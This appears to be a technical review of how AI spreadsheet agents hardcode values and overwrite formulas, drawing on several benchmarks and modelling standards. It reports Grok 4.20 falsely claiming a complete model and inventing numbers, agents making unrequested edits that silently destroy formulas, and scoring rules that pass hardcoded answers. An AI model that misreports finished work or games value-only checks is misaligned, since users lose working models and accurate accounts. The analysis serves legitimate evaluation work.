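Claude in Excel tends to hardcode values, but it doesn't always do so. It once hardcoded an entire financial model, but Yen and colleagues also write that it usually avoided major formula problems and that it completed a hard task about dividing the proceeds of an investment. On tasks of medium difficulty or below, its workbooks were nearly always complete and correct. Its smaller lapses included a formula that calculated overheads as 0.26 times revenue, although the ratio belonged in a table of assumptions.

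ChatGPT Pro varied just as much. In one easy task it built eleven named tables, which let formulas refer to columns by their headings and include new rows automatically. In another, its model sheet contained a few lines of text and no formulas, although the rest of the workbook was carefully made. Difficulty therefore can't explain every case, even if the Excel agents hardcoded more on harder tasks.

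The only percentage for hardcoding, 24.7% for GPT-5.4, covers the answer sheets, where the agent reports its results, but not the sheets where it does the calculations. Some of the plain numbers in GPT-5.4's multiple-choice lookup tables may have been the answer options printed in the question, which an agent has to type in because there is nothing to calculate them from. The figure also comes from a single older model in the researchers' own harness, so it is weak evidence of how often agents working in Excel hardcode values.

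A workbook may also lack formulas because the agent didn't finish the task, rather than because it hardcoded values. On one hard task, Kimi K2.5 set up sheets for all 20 questions but left 62% of its answer sheets empty. Grok 4.20 declared the same task finished after eight tool calls. It had added no formulas, but it claimed to have built a complete 30-year model and reported made-up numbers. The finding that hardcoded values were usually correct is based on the Excel agents and ChatGPT Pro, so it doesn't cover Grok's invented answers.

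### Results for newer models

Poeltl and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on the 101 tasks of MBABench-2.0. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 16% of them. Its failed workbooks didn't necessarily break the rule against hardcoded numbers in formulas, which is one of 129 grading criteria. A workbook fails if any final answer is wrong, and the best agents got a large share of the answers wrong on harder tasks.

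A workbook that passes may also contain hardcoded numbers. The pass rule allows up to eight violations, spread over four levels of importance, because the judge can make mistakes. In a sample of real attempts, the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, missed 11.1% of the violations that experts found and wrongly flagged 1.82% of the criteria that a workbook met.

Those error rates would matter little for a rough estimate. If 20% of workbooks broke the rule against hardcoded numbers and the judge made mistakes on this rule at its average rates, it would catch 88.9% of the violations, or 17.8% of all workbooks. It would also wrongly flag 1.5% of all workbooks, so it would report a rate of about 19%. A language model can therefore measure hardcoding well enough if someone counts its verdicts on that one criterion.

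A newer agent can get every number right and still leave fixed values where formulas belong. In one hard task, agents had to forecast a company's finances for each day of ten years and answer 130 questions about the results. Claude Fable 5.1, working in Anthropic's Cowork product, was the only agent to answer all 130 correctly. But it failed the task because it had hardcoded the dates and the ten-year horizon, and its financial model broke when key inputs changed substantially.

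Of the 14 agents that attempted this task outside the researchers' own harness, 11 built a timeline that was hard to shift or extend. This is the clearest count for recent agents, but it covers only one task and one kind of hardcoding. A user would have to edit the forecast by hand to make it start a year later, but might have no trouble changing a price.

The Excel add-ins also produced workbooks that were harder to audit than those the same models produced on their makers' own web pages. The add-ins' workbooks often lacked named inputs, sources for assumptions and notes on the formulas. This fits the earlier finding about the Excel products, although poor documentation is a different fault from a missing formula.

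### Why a correct number can pass

MBABench and its successor check formulas because they are meant to grade the quality of a workbook. Many other benchmarks check only the numbers, so the thousands of spreadsheet tasks they have given agents don't show how often the agents hardcoded the answers.

*SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* contains 321 tasks based on business workbooks. Agents complete financial models in 100 of them, repair errors in another 100, fill in templates in 97 and make charts in 24. For all but the chart tasks, experts remove part of a finished reference workbook or insert errors into it, and the agent has to restore the missing part or correct the errors.

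The scoring works in three steps:

1. A comparison of the input workbook with the reference identifies the target cells, which are the cells whose values or formulas have to change.
2. The modification score is the percentage of those cells whose computed values match the reference after the agent has finished.
3. The accuracy score counts a task as solved only if every cell in the workbook matches, including those that didn't need to change.

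The modification score compares computed values, so an agent that types `12000` into an empty cost cell scores the same as one that writes `=B7*B4`.

If the stricter accuracy score also compares values, it wouldn't detect erased formulas. An agent could restore every missing formula correctly, recalculate the workbook and then erase all the formulas by saving only their values, and the task would still count as solved.

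The definition of the accuracy score requires cells to "match" without specifying whether that means values or formulas. *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* also lists as a limitation that exact matching may undercount solutions that are equivalent but written differently, which sounds more like a comparison of formulas.

Still, the benchmark probably compares computed values rather than formulas, though only the evaluation code could confirm this. Poeltl and colleagues describe the grading that way, and the results support their description. Claude Opus 4.6 matched every cell in 52.58% of the template tasks, which require changing about 66 cells on average. That would be hard if the agent had to write every formula exactly as the experts did, since `=B7*B4` and `=B4*B7` would count as different.

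The original *SpreadsheetBench* (2024) appears to guard against hardcoded values. Each of its 912 instructions comes with several workbooks that have the same layout but different data, and an agent's script has to produce the right output for all of them. A script that always writes 12000 into B8 would fail if any workbook had a different price.

But running the script on workbooks with different inputs doesn't test whether the finished workbooks still update. Suppose the script calculates B8 itself and writes the result as a fixed number. It writes 12000 in a workbook with a price of 20 and 15000 in one with a price of 25. Both numbers are correct, so the script passes, but B8 wouldn't update in either workbook if someone later changed the price. To catch this, the checker would have to change an input after the script had finished and recalculate.

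According to Yen and colleagues, Anthropic cited SpreadsheetBench when it released Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI cited it for ChatGPT Agent. Shortcut (2025), which released a cleaned-up version called SpreadsheetBench Verified, acknowledges that the benchmark evaluates only whether cell values are correct, and that professional work also needs correct formulas, among other things. An agent can therefore score high on SpreadsheetBench whether it writes formulas everywhere or not at all.

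Formulas would be easiest to check in the tests that ignore them. In a task with fixed target cells, a checker could test whether each cell contains a formula where the reference has one, without a language model or an expert. When an agent builds a workbook from scratch, it chooses its own layout, so net profit might be in B11 or on another sheet. Yen and colleagues therefore needed a model to grade the workbooks, and more than 700 hours of expert work to develop the rubric and test the model's grading.

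### Scores for repairing embedded constants

One set of results in *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* seems to bear directly on hardcoding. Its debugging tasks cover ten types of error, and one of them is the embedded constant. The instructions don't tell the agent where the errors are, but they can include "hardcoded values that should be formulas" in a list of things to look for. These are the modification scores for that type:

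| Model | Embedded constants |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5 |
| GLM-5 | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 12.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 12.2 |

It would be natural to read the first row as "Claude Opus 4.6 replaced 39.5% of the embedded constants with references". The scoring doesn't support that. Suppose the tax formula in B10 of the example workbook is `=B9*0.2`, although the tax rate in B5 is 25%. Tax is then 1,600 instead of 2,000, and net profit is 6,400 instead of 6,000. Both cells are targets, because both values have to change. An agent could leave B10 in any of these states:

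| What B10 contains | Tax | Net profit | Score | Net profit if the tax rate rises to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `=B9*0.2` (unchanged) | 1,600 | 6,400 | 0 | 6,400 |
| `=B9*B5` | 2,000 | 6,000 | 100 | 5,600 |
| `=B9*0.25` | 2,000 | 6,000 | 100 | 6,000 |
| `2000` | 2,000 | 6,000 | 100 | 6,000 |

All three versions get full marks, but only `=B9*B5` removes the fault. The formula with 0.25 still has an embedded constant, and the plain 2000 is worse than the original because tax no longer depends on profit.

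A single repair can also fix several target cells. In the example, correcting B10 makes net profit in B11 correct without a separate edit. In a large model, one constant can affect hundreds of cells, and the average debugging task has 656.6 cells to change. An agent might therefore repair one influential constant, miss several minor ones and still score well.

If the constant had been 0.25 from the start, an agent that did nothing would score 100. B10 would be a target, because its formula has to change, but its value would already match the reference.

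The low scores suggest that the constants in these tasks had mostly produced wrong figures before the agent received the file. An untouched workbook would score at least the percentage of target cells that were already correct, and MiniMax M2.5 scored 12.2. Unless MiniMax damaged correct cells, at most about an eighth of the target cells started with the right value.

The scores measure how well an agent finds constants that already cause visible errors and gets the right figures to appear. They also put an upper limit on proper repairs, which even for the best model make up at most 39.5% of the target cells on average. They don't measure how well agents find constants that still agree with their inputs, which is harder and is the usual case in a workbook that an agent has just hardcoded.

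The scores also don't measure how often agents create embedded constants, because experts inserted the constants in these workbooks on purpose. An agent could be poor at finding other people's hardcoded values and still avoid them in its own formulas, or the reverse.

### Editing existing workbooks

When an agent builds a workbook, the fault is usually a formula it never wrote, but when it edits one, it can destroy formulas that already work.

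A rate measured on one kind of task therefore can't be used for the other. An agent that hardcodes every model it builds might still change a label in an existing workbook without damaging any formulas. Another agent might write excellent formulas, then erase every formula in the workbook, including the owner's, by saving a copy that contains only values.

Much of the editing evidence comes from *Finch* (2025), a benchmark of finance and accounting work. Many of its files come from Enron, an energy company whose emails and spreadsheets became public after it failed. The researchers inferred employees' tasks from email threads and successive versions of the same spreadsheet, which gave them 172 workflows. Many of these require the agent to change an existing file. The median number of formulas per workflow is 212, and the average is about 21,500.

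Human graders judged each agent's work by comparing the original file, the reference and the agent's output side by side. They were supposed to fail any workflow with a serious unintended change. GPT-5-mini, a language model, also graded the results. For editing tasks, it received one list of differences between the original and the agent's version, and another between the original and the reference.

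The two methods sometimes disagreed, and *Finch* reports that the people were wrong in some of those cases. For example, they missed formulas that had been "silently replaced with static values". This is direct evidence that agents overwrite formulas during realistic editing work, and that people can miss it even when they are looking for mistakes.

Based on the published agreement figures, replaced formulas that only the grading model caught can explain at most 16 of the 344 results. People passed 43 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 172 workflows, and the grading model agreed on 88.4% of those, or 38, so it failed the other five. By the same calculation, it failed 11 of the 66 GPT 5.1 Pro workflows that people passed.

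The true number is probably lower, because among those 16 the model sometimes failed a workbook for turning a formula into a constant when the change was harmless. But the total number of workflows with overwritten formulas could still be higher than 16. Some workflows that failed for other reasons may also have lost formulas, and both the people and the model may have missed some losses.

*Finch* also scores agents on whether they avoided changes that nobody had asked for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met this standard in 55.8% of workflows and Claude Opus 4.5 in 64.0%. The failures did not necessarily involve overwritten formulas, because the standard covers any unnecessary or unexpected change. GPT-5-mini also assigned this score together with three others in a single step, which *Finch* warns may have blurred the distinctions between them. Both Claude models date from 2025, and newer ones may make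 fewer such changes.

Other benchmarks provide a few more cases. In a debugging task from *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2*, Claude Opus 4.6 had to correct only the font colours in a company valuation. In one cell, it changed the number from −0.3 to 0.3 instead of colouring it blue. No formula was lost, because the cell held an input.

Agents also sometimes replace the file or sheet they were supposed to edit. Yen and colleagues found that ChatGPT Pro often overwrote the assumption and cover sheets supplied with a task. Claude on the web frequently rebuilt the whole workbook, even in an accounts receivable task where it only had to fill in blanks or update some numbers. *Finch* also mentions agents that created a new spreadsheet instead of modifying the original. Rebuilding a workbook puts every formula in it at risk, because the agent has to write each one again. None of these reports gives the number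 of formulas lost.

The remaining case comes from Microsoft's internal evaluation, in which a chat-based model overwrote calculated fields while updating a company's financial model. This case and the replaced formulas in *Finch* show that the problem occurs in ordinary editing. None of these cases includes a count of the formulas that could have been replaced, so we can't calculate a rate from them.

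Researchers could calculate the rate of hardcoding without running any agents again, as long as they kept the original and edited files. They would list the formulas that the task gave no reason to change, then count how many had become plain numbers. If the agent had inserted rows or columns, they would first have to match each old cell to its new position.

They would need to report two rates, because one value-only save can destroy more formulas than many small mistakes. Imagine 100 editing tasks on workbooks with 200 formulas each, or 20,000 formulas in all:

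| What the agent did | Tasks with a lost formula | Formulas lost |
|---|---|---|
| Saved one workbook with only its values | 1% | 1% |
| Overwrote a single formula in each of ten workbooks | 10% | 0.05% |

The second agent is ten times as likely to damage a given workbook, but it replaces only a twentieth as many formulas. It may also be more dangerous. The owner of the workbook damaged by the first agent will probably notice that nothing responds to a new input, while the owners of the ten damaged by the second will see most of their figures change as expected.

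## When is a fixed number the right choice?

An agent should enter a fixed number if the workbook has nothing to calculate it from, or if the user needs it to stay the same. But a typed 12000 looks the same whether or not the agent had a good reason to enter it, so the next reader needs some sign that the number is meant to be fixed.

### Inputs and historical figures

The price in B2 of the example workbook is a typed number because no other cell determines it. A reader can see from its label and its place among the inputs that it's safe to change. An agent that adds an input should put it in the same area and record where it came from. The format for this in Mintlify's copy of Anthropic's spreadsheet skill includes the document or system, the date, the specific reference and any web address. Another version of the skill, Anthropic's *XLSX*, also requires a note for a number that came from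 the user. *The FAST Standard* (2019), the FAST Standard Organisation's rules for financial models, calls for a visible comments column on the input sheet instead of cell comments, because the column also appears on print-outs.

Historical figures are also inputs. *Financial Model Formatting*, a guide from the training firm Financial Edge, describes them as facts with a reliable source that shouldn't change, unlike assumptions about the future. Last year's revenue and cost are therefore typed in, but last year's profit margin should still be a formula because it can be calculated from the revenue and cost already in the workbook.

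It's less obvious what to do when a real figure replaces a forecast. An agent asked to enter September's sales may find a forecast formula in the September cell and type over it. ICAEW's *Financial Modelling Code* (2024), which draws on a comparison of seven modelling methodologies, advises against this, because some forecasts can easily stay in place by accident. It recommends separate areas for forecasts and actual figures, with formulas that select between them. If C2 holds the forecast and C3 is for the actual figure, C4 could contain:

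```text
=IF(C3="",C2,C3)
```

C4 shows the forecast until someone enters an actual figure in C3. The forecast formula survives, so the user can compare the two.

An input area can also contain a cell that should be a formula. In ICAEW's example, a table of percentages must add up to 100%, so the last one should be calculated from the others.

### What modelling standards say about constants and colours

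Both standards separate inputs from calculations. ICAEW recommends keeping inputs, calculations and outputs on different sheets or in marked sections of one sheet. The FAST Standard Organisation groups sheets by purpose, but admits that inputs are hard to place, because the calculations depend on them and users also want the main ones next to the results. AAT Comment, an accounting magazine, points out that keeping changeable values out of formulas lets the owner lock every formula cell and still let people edit the inputs.

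Standards differ on whether formulas may contain fixed numbers. Slides from the Financial Modeling Institute (2018) include the instruction "NEVER HARDCODE!" and give `=A5 * .025 + 4.9` as a formula never to write. The FAST Standard Organisation allows universal constants, such as 24 hours in a day or 12 months in a year. It also allows constants that the builder embeds to stop people changing them. For example, a builder might embed the period length in a model with six-month periods because the model may not have enough columns for monthly ones.

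ICAEW also accepts 24 in a formula that converts days to hours, but not as a number of staff, which could change. A constant that never changes may still need its own labelled cell if a reader wouldn't recognise it. ICAEW's example is 3.28084, the number of feet in a metre. It advises against making separate inputs of the 1 and 0 that stand for true and false, because that would make formulas harder to read.

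The formula `=B9*0.25` in B10 of the profit workbook is wrong under all of these rules because it hardcodes the tax rate, and governments change tax rates.

Colour conventions conflict more directly:

| Font colour | FAST | Anthropic's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | A link to a value on another sheet | A typed input |
| Red | A value that another sheet uses | A link to another file |

Anthropic's skill requires an agent editing an existing workbook to find the input cells by their colour or shading and write only in those cells. Workbooks that follow FAST use blue text for links, which are formulas, so an agent that took blue text to mean an input would overwrite them. The skill also requires the agent to follow the file's own conventions and leave existing formulas untouched, and an agent that checked the cell's contents would avoid the mistake. ICAEW recommends marking inputs with a fill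 colour or border, not font colour alone, and including a key that explains the formatting.

### Figures that have to stay as they were

An auditor reviewing a September decision needs the figures the board saw in September. If the board saw a net profit of 6,000 and someone has since raised the price to 25, the formula in B11 now gives 7,500. Someone therefore has to save the figures as fixed values at the time of the decision, preferably in a separate file or sheet with a label such as "Values at 30 September 2026. Does not update." Microsoft recommends copying the workbook before replacing formulas with their results.

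`TODAY()` causes a similar problem within a single sheet. Suppose an invoice has `=TODAY()` in B1 as its issue date and `=B1+30` in B2 as its due date. When the invoice is issued on 1 October, the due date is 31 October. If the customer opens the file on 20 October, the due date changes to 19 November. The agent should type the issue date as a fixed date but keep the due date formula, which is still useful.

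Random draws need to be saved as fixed values if anyone will act on them. An accountant who picks 25 invoices at random to check has to be able to find the same 25 the next day. A note beside the list should give the date of the draw and how it was made, so nobody expects the list to change when new invoices arrive.

Some add-ins let a formula send a prompt to a language model, which may answer differently each time. GPT for Work's *Replace GPT formulas with results in Excel* describes a command that turns these formulas into static values so they don't recalculate. The vendor says users can recover the original formulas from the workbook's version history. Keeping the prompt in a neighbouring cell would be safer, because a reader who sees only the answer can't tell what the prompt was.

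Microsoft also suggests replacing formulas with their results to speed up a workbook with many complex formulas, or replacing just part of a formula. In its example, a car buyer's down payment is a percentage of annual income. The income won't change for now, so the buyer fixes the down payment in the formula while trying out different loans. This leaves an embedded constant, which would violate the modelling standards. The buyer could get the same result by keeping the formula live and leaving the income cell unchanged.

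### Figures the workbook can't calculate

A formula can refer to a cell in another workbook. If the recipient doesn't have that file, the formula can't be recalculated, and the cached value is the only copy of the figure. According to Anthropic's skill, an agent can lose that value too, because openpyxl drops it when saving. LibreOffice then can't find the other file, so it writes `#NAME?` in the cell and deletes every link in the workbook. The skill's recalculation script therefore doesn't run on such a file by default, and the agent has to copy the values from the original first.

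A fixed number can preserve information that a formula linked to another workbook would lose. The FAST Standard Organisation advises against most direct links between files. It recommends transferring the data by hand from an export sheet in one workbook to an import sheet in the other, and treating the imported figures much like inputs. The recipient needs to know the source file's name and the date of the transfer.

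Other figures come from methods that don't fit well in cells, such as the circular calculation of interest and debt in the Claude agent's financial model. ICAEW suggests removing the circularity with algebra or a simplifying assumption. If that fails, a macro (a small program inside the workbook) can paste the calculated interest into an input cell as a number, let the workbook recalculate, and repeat until the two values agree. ICAEW requires a clear warning that the current values may not be live, such as a check cell. This cell could subtract the pasted interest from the calculated interest, so a result other than 0 would mean that an input had changed and the macro needed to run again.

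A number calculated in Python needs more explanation, because the user may not have the script. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 simulations of next year's sales and enters the average. It should name the method and keep copies of the inputs it used. If E2 holds the price used in the simulation, this formula warns the reader when the price in B2 has changed:

```text
=IF(B2=E2,"Current","Price changed: run again")
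```

An agent may also mistake a limit of its own tools for a limit of the spreadsheet. Anthropic's skill forbids hardcoded results but tells the agent to sort, filter and remove duplicates in Python, because the version of LibreOffice it uses can't evaluate Excel's newer functions for these tasks. In a recent version of Excel, those functions would have given the user a list that updates itself. The fixed list may still be a reasonable compromise, but the agent should label it as one.

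### When the request is ambiguous

If a user asks for values only, the agent should provide them in a new file so that the original keeps its formulas. It should also add a note to the sheet for readers who never saw the request.

Most requests don't specify whether a cell should hold a formula or a fixed number. One view is that an agent should always preserve and write formulas. Anthropic's skill comes close to this, and Nous Research adapted some of Anthropic's other spreadsheet instructions into a skill that describes its separation of blue inputs from black formulas as "non-negotiable". Another view is that the agent should follow the purpose of the sheet. Two of ICAEW's twenty principles support this by advising people to focus on a spreadsheet's purposes and tailor its design to its audience. The agent can also ask the user, which avoids a guess but interrupts the work, and fails if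 nobody is there to answer.

If a user asks an agent to "add the Q3 totals" and the sheet has monthly figures for July to September, an agent that always writes formulas would enter a SUM formula. An agent that follows the sheet's purpose would probably do the same, especially if the Q1 and Q2 totals are formulas. Asking the user whether they want a formula or a fixed number would only waste their time.

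A user may attach a report and want the agent to copy its Q3 totals into a sheet without monthly figures. The agent should type those totals in as inputs and name the report as their source. Even a strict rule in favour of formulas shouldn't prevent this, because the workbook contains nothing to add up.

It is harder to tell whether "Send the client a clean copy" calls for fixed numbers. The client may want to test other prices, which requires formulas, or may only need to read the results. "Clean" could also mean a copy without internal notes. Keeping every formula could reveal how the business sets its prices, and any links to internal files would break. The FAST Standard Organisation accepts separate workbooks for different recipients, partly for confidentiality. But replacing the formulas isn't enough to protect confidential inputs. For example, a values-only copy of the profit workbook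 would still show the 60% cost ratio in B4.

The agent can't decide how to handle this request from the sheet's purpose, because the original and the copy may have different purposes. It should ask the user, or prepare the copy and let the user check it before it goes out.

### The cost of a wrong guess

The strongest argument for defaulting to formulas is that an unwanted formula is much easier to correct than an unwanted number. If the agent writes `=SUM(B2:B4)` and the user wanted a number, the user can paste the result as a value in seconds. If the agent types 60000 and the user wanted a formula, someone has to notice the hardcoded value and work out the original calculation.

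A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that the user wants a live formula. Let a be the cost of supplying a formula to someone who wanted a number, and b the cost of supplying a number to someone who wanted a formula. The expected cost of writing a formula is (1 − p)a, and that of writing a number is pb. A formula is the better guess when

p > a / (a + b).

Suppose a is one minute and b is an hour for the Q3 totals. The agent should then write a formula if there is more than a 1.6% chance that the user wants one. If the chance is 95%, writing a formula loses an average of three seconds, much less than it takes to answer a question.

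For the client's copy, by contrast, including formulas by mistake is worse than leaving them out. A client who receives only values can ask for a working model, which might take ten minutes. But nobody can take back a confidential formula once the client has it. If repairing that damage would take ten hours, the agent should include formulas only if it's more than 98% sure that the user wants the client to have them. At even odds, sending values loses five minutes on average, so it's worth asking the user a question that takes two minutes to answer.

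The reversal depends on whether the original workbook is kept, not on the exact size of these invented figures. If the agent replaces the formulas in the only copy and sends that, the client gets the right file, but the user no longer has a working model.

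## How can an agent edit a workbook and keep its formulas?

An agent that edits a workbook through code can keep the workbook's formulas by writing to one copy, reading results from another and leaving the original file unchanged. Developers can also add safeguards to the agent's tools and instructions, although nobody appears to have published a test of how much hardcoding either prevents.

### The two-copy method

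Suppose a user asks an agent to raise the price in the example workbook to 25, add the net profit per unit in row 12, and report how net profit changes. This script does all three:

```python
import subprocess
from openpyxl import load_workbook

# copy for reading results
values = load_workbook("profit.xlsx", data_only=True, read_only=True)
print(values.active["B11"].value)            # 6000

# copy for writing
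book = load_workbook("profit.xlsx")
sheet = book.active
sheet["B2"] = 25
sheet["A12"] = "Net profit per unit"
sheet["B12"] = "=B11/B3"
book.save("edited.xlsx")

def recalculate(path):
    subprocess.run(["soffice", "--headless", "--convert-to", "xlsx",
                    "--outdir", "recalculated", path], check=True)

recalculate("edited.xlsx")
result = load_workbook("recalculated/edited.xlsx",
                       data_only=True, read_only=True)
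print(result.active["B11"].value)            # 7500
print(result.active["B12"].value)            # 7.5
```

The `recalculate` function starts LibreOffice without a window. LibreOffice computes the formulas and saves the workbook, now with cached values, in a folder called "recalculated". Each step guards against a different mistake:

| Step | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Save under a new name | Destroying the only copy of a formula |
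| Open the value copy with `read_only=True` | Saving a copy that has no formulas, because openpyxl raises an error when a script tries to save a read-only workbook |
| Write in a copy opened in the default mode | Losing formulas in cells that the script never touches |
| Write only to B2, A12 and B12 | Replacing neighbouring formulas with their results |
| Write `=B11/B3` instead of 7.5 | Adding a new hardcoded value |
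| Recalculate before reading | Reporting `None` or the old 6,000 as the new net profit |

The current text of Anthropic's spreadsheet skill also requires agents to load a model twice to read it, and warns that saving the value-only copy permanently replaces every formula. It doesn't mention `read_only=True`, which would raise an error if the agent tried to save that copy.

If openpyxl was the last program to save `profit.xlsx`, the agent has to recalculate that file before it can read any formula results. Openpyxl also drops macros unless the script passes `keep_vba=True`.

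Inserting a row is riskier than adding one at the bottom, because openpyxl moves the cells down but doesn't update the references in their formulas. If the agent inserts an empty row above cost in the original workbook, cost moves to B9 and profit to B10, but the profit formula is still `=B7-B8`, and B8 is now empty. Profit becomes 20,000 and net profit becomes −8,000. The workbook still has all five formulas, but three of them are wrong. The spreadsheet skill in Nous Research's *productivity xlsx* includes a separate script that inserts and deletes rows and adjusts the references.

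An agent can avoid openpyxl's side effects by editing the file's XML directly, but this takes more care. In a session reproduced in *SkillFlow*, an agent tried to preserve both formulas and cached values this way. The workbook stored its text differently than the agent had expected, and the agent had to repair a block of cells and save the file again.

### What can go wrong in recalculation

LibreOffice lacks some of Excel's functions. When it can't evaluate one, it writes the error `#NAME?` into the file. Anthropic's skill sorts the newer functions into two groups:

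- TEXTJOIN, CONCAT, IFS, SWITCH, MAXIFS and MINIFS work if the script adds the prefix `_xlfn.`, which Excel uses in the file but hides from the user.
- XLOOKUP, XMATCH, SORT, FILTER, UNIQUE and SEQUENCE don't work in the version of LibreOffice that the skill relies on, so the agent must avoid them.

The second group can be more dangerous in a newer version of LibreOffice, which does evaluate these functions. Because openpyxl doesn't store the information that lets a list fill several cells, only the first cell gets a value, and the skill's recalculation script reports no errors.

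That script returns the number of formulas and errors, with the addresses of up to 100 cells for each type of error. It exits normally even when it finds errors, so an agent that checks only whether the command succeeded could hand over a workbook with errors in it. If an error seems to have been there before the edit, the agent must check the same cell in the original workbook.

Anthropic's script overwrites the agent's file with the recalculated workbook, and so does the command in Nous Research's finance skill, which saves the result in the same folder under the same name. Keeping the two files separate, as in the example, lets the agent choose which one to hand over. If the owner's workbook already uses XLOOKUP, the agent can use LibreOffice's version only for checking and hand over `edited.xlsx`, which LibreOffice has not changed. Excel will calculate the results when it opens the file,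 but previewers and other programs that can't calculate will show empty cells.

Recalculating in Excel avoids the problem of missing functions. Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) chose Excel to train the spreadsheet agent in *Spreadsheet-RL* partly for this reason, although it made the work slower and tied it to Windows. To check each finished workbook, they had to open it in Excel, recalculate it and compare it with a reference, so they built a queue to run these checks in the background.

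A formula can recalculate without an error and still return the wrong value, so Anthropic recommends writing two or three formulas and checking that they use the right cells before filling a whole grid.

### Separate tools for values and formulas

The script above is safe only if the agent writes it that way every time. A harness can enforce part of the method by giving the agent specific tools instead of letting it write arbitrary code.

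Yen and colleagues built a harness for MBABench that has 19 tools and recalculates the workbook after every write. The agent writes with `edit_cells` and `set_cell_formula`, and reads with tools such as `get_cell_range` and `get_formula`. The instructions cover which tool to use for formulas, and the harness blocks calls that break its rules. It also reloads the workbook before each round of work, so the agent sees the file's current contents instead of relying on its memory of earlier edits.

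These tools made formulas available, but GPT-5.4's answer sheets show that agents didn't always use them. Yen and colleagues didn't test the same model without the formula tool or the recalculation, so their effect could be large or zero.

Chi and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of tools. They tested a small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, on SpreadsheetBench and added one part of their system at a time:

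| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Model with basic access to the workbook | 12.0% |
| With spreadsheet instructions, a code tool and a tool that recalculates and reads | 15.6% |
| With six more spreadsheet tools | 19.3% |
| After training on spreadsheet tasks | 23.4% |

One of the six tools, `fill_formula`, fills target cells with a formula. The others inspect a range, find cells, clear cells, and delete rows or columns. Chi and colleagues added all six together, so the gain of 3.7 percentage points can't be credited to `fill_formula` alone. They also didn't measure hardcoding, so the model may have solved more tasks while hardcoding values just as often.

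The instructions should also protect existing formulas by requiring the agent to inspect small ranges, plan the smallest edit needed, make it, and then check values, formulas and formatting. The agent can make up to 20 read requests at once but only one write at a time. If it needed to correct ten town names, for example, it would do so without rewriting the revenue column.

A harness could go further and stop a number from replacing a formula by accident. The tool for writing values would first check what the cell contains:

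```python
def set_value(sheet, address, value, replace_formula=False):
    cell = sheet[address]
    if cell.data_type == "f" and not replace_formula:
        raise ValueError(f"{address} contains {cell.value}")
    cell.value = value
```

If the agent tried to write 15000 into B8, it would get the message "B8 contains =B7*B4" and the formula would stay. To replace the formula, the agent would have to repeat the call with `replace_formula=True`, which would record that the replacement was deliberate. The check adds almost no overhead, but it works only if the agent has no other way to write to the file. It also doesn't catch an empty cell that should hold a formula, or a constant inside a new formula.

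### Showing formulas beside their results

An agent is more likely to notice a formula if the harness displays it whenever the agent reads the cell. openpyxl can't return a formula and its result together, but a harness can load both copies and combine them into one listing:

```text
B7    Revenue       20000    =B2*B3
B8    Cost          12000    =B7*B4
B9    Profit         8000    =B7-B8
```

Nous Research's *productivity xlsx* includes a tool that lists formulas alongside their cached values, and Microsoft's agent receives a workbook summary that serves a similar purpose.

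A full listing becomes very long for a large workbook. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (Cheng, 2026) describes a way to shorten it using R1C1 notation, which can identify cells by their position relative to the formula. For example, `RC[-1]` is the cell immediately to the left. In the list of towns, `=B2*$F$1` and `=B3*$F$1` both become `=RC[-1]*R1C6`, so a program can recognise copies of a formula by checking for identical text.

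The program builds its summary in these steps:

1. It looks down each column for long runs of the same R1C1 formula.
2. It follows the references in those formulas to find the columns of data they use.
3. It finds other long columns that contain a single type of data, such as dates.
4. It joins neighbouring columns of similar height into tables and identifies their headers.
5. It describes each column by its location, data type, formula and a few values from the top and bottom. Cells outside the tables appear one by one, with their values and formulas.

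In Cheng's example, the last column of a 909-row sales table multiplies price by quantity. The summary describes that column's 909 formulas with one formula and four sample values, so a model needs to read only a few of the numbers to tell that the whole column is calculated. If someone had typed a number over one of the formulas, the summary should show that too, because the number would interrupt the run of identical formulas.

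Cheng tested the method with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 50 combinations of a worksheet and a request, and compared it with an older method that sends the model the full contents of any range it requests. Twelve requests needed no data from the sheet. The summary alone was enough for 11 of the other 38. For the remaining 27, the model asked for 77% fewer cells and used 86% fewer tokens with the summary than without it.

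Cheng also ran every case three times with each method. The older method failed at least once in 22 of the 50 cases, and the new one succeeded on all three runs in 16 of those 22. This probably overstates the improvement, because Cheng chose the 22 cases based on the older method's failures and doesn't report how the new method did on the other 28. The older method succeeded on all three runs in those 28, or 56% of the cases. If all the cases were equally hard, a method that was no better would succeed on all three runs in about 12 of the 22. But those 22 were probably harder than average, so the real improvement may be larger than the gap between 12 and 16.

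Cheng's company sells the tool that uses this method, and the older method comes from another of its products. The reduction in tokens is still plausible, since one line replaces hundreds. But the test didn't measure hardcoding, and many of the requests were for a formula or an analysis rather than an edit to the sheet.

The method is also less suited to financial models, because it detects only formulas that repeat down a column. Financial models usually put years or months in columns and repeat their formulas across a row, so a program using this method would list many of their cells one at a time. Cheng regards such rows as less common and proposes to handle them in a later version.

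### Written instructions

Instructions are the easiest measure to add because they require no new software. Anthropic's skill forbids hardcoded results and requires every assumption to have its own labelled cell, so that formulas refer to that cell instead of containing a constant.

Other parts of the skill could lead an agent to replace formulas with values. The skill recommends pandas for moving large amounts of data in or out of a workbook, and an older version from Anthropic shows `read_excel` and `to_excel` in the same short example. That example saves to a new file, but an agent that used the two functions to update an existing workbook would lose its formulas.

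These instructions reach working products. Simon Willison, a software developer, asked Claude's consumer app for a copy of its skills folder and found a spreadsheet skill in it. But Anthropic provides its published skills as demonstrations and cautions that Claude's behaviour may differ from them, so they don't prove what any particular Claude product does today.

*Skill Transfer* has the best available test of the skill, using a version from June 2026. The researchers gave several models 200 SpreadsheetBench tasks, with and without it. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

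| Model | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 55.0 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.5 | 25.5 |

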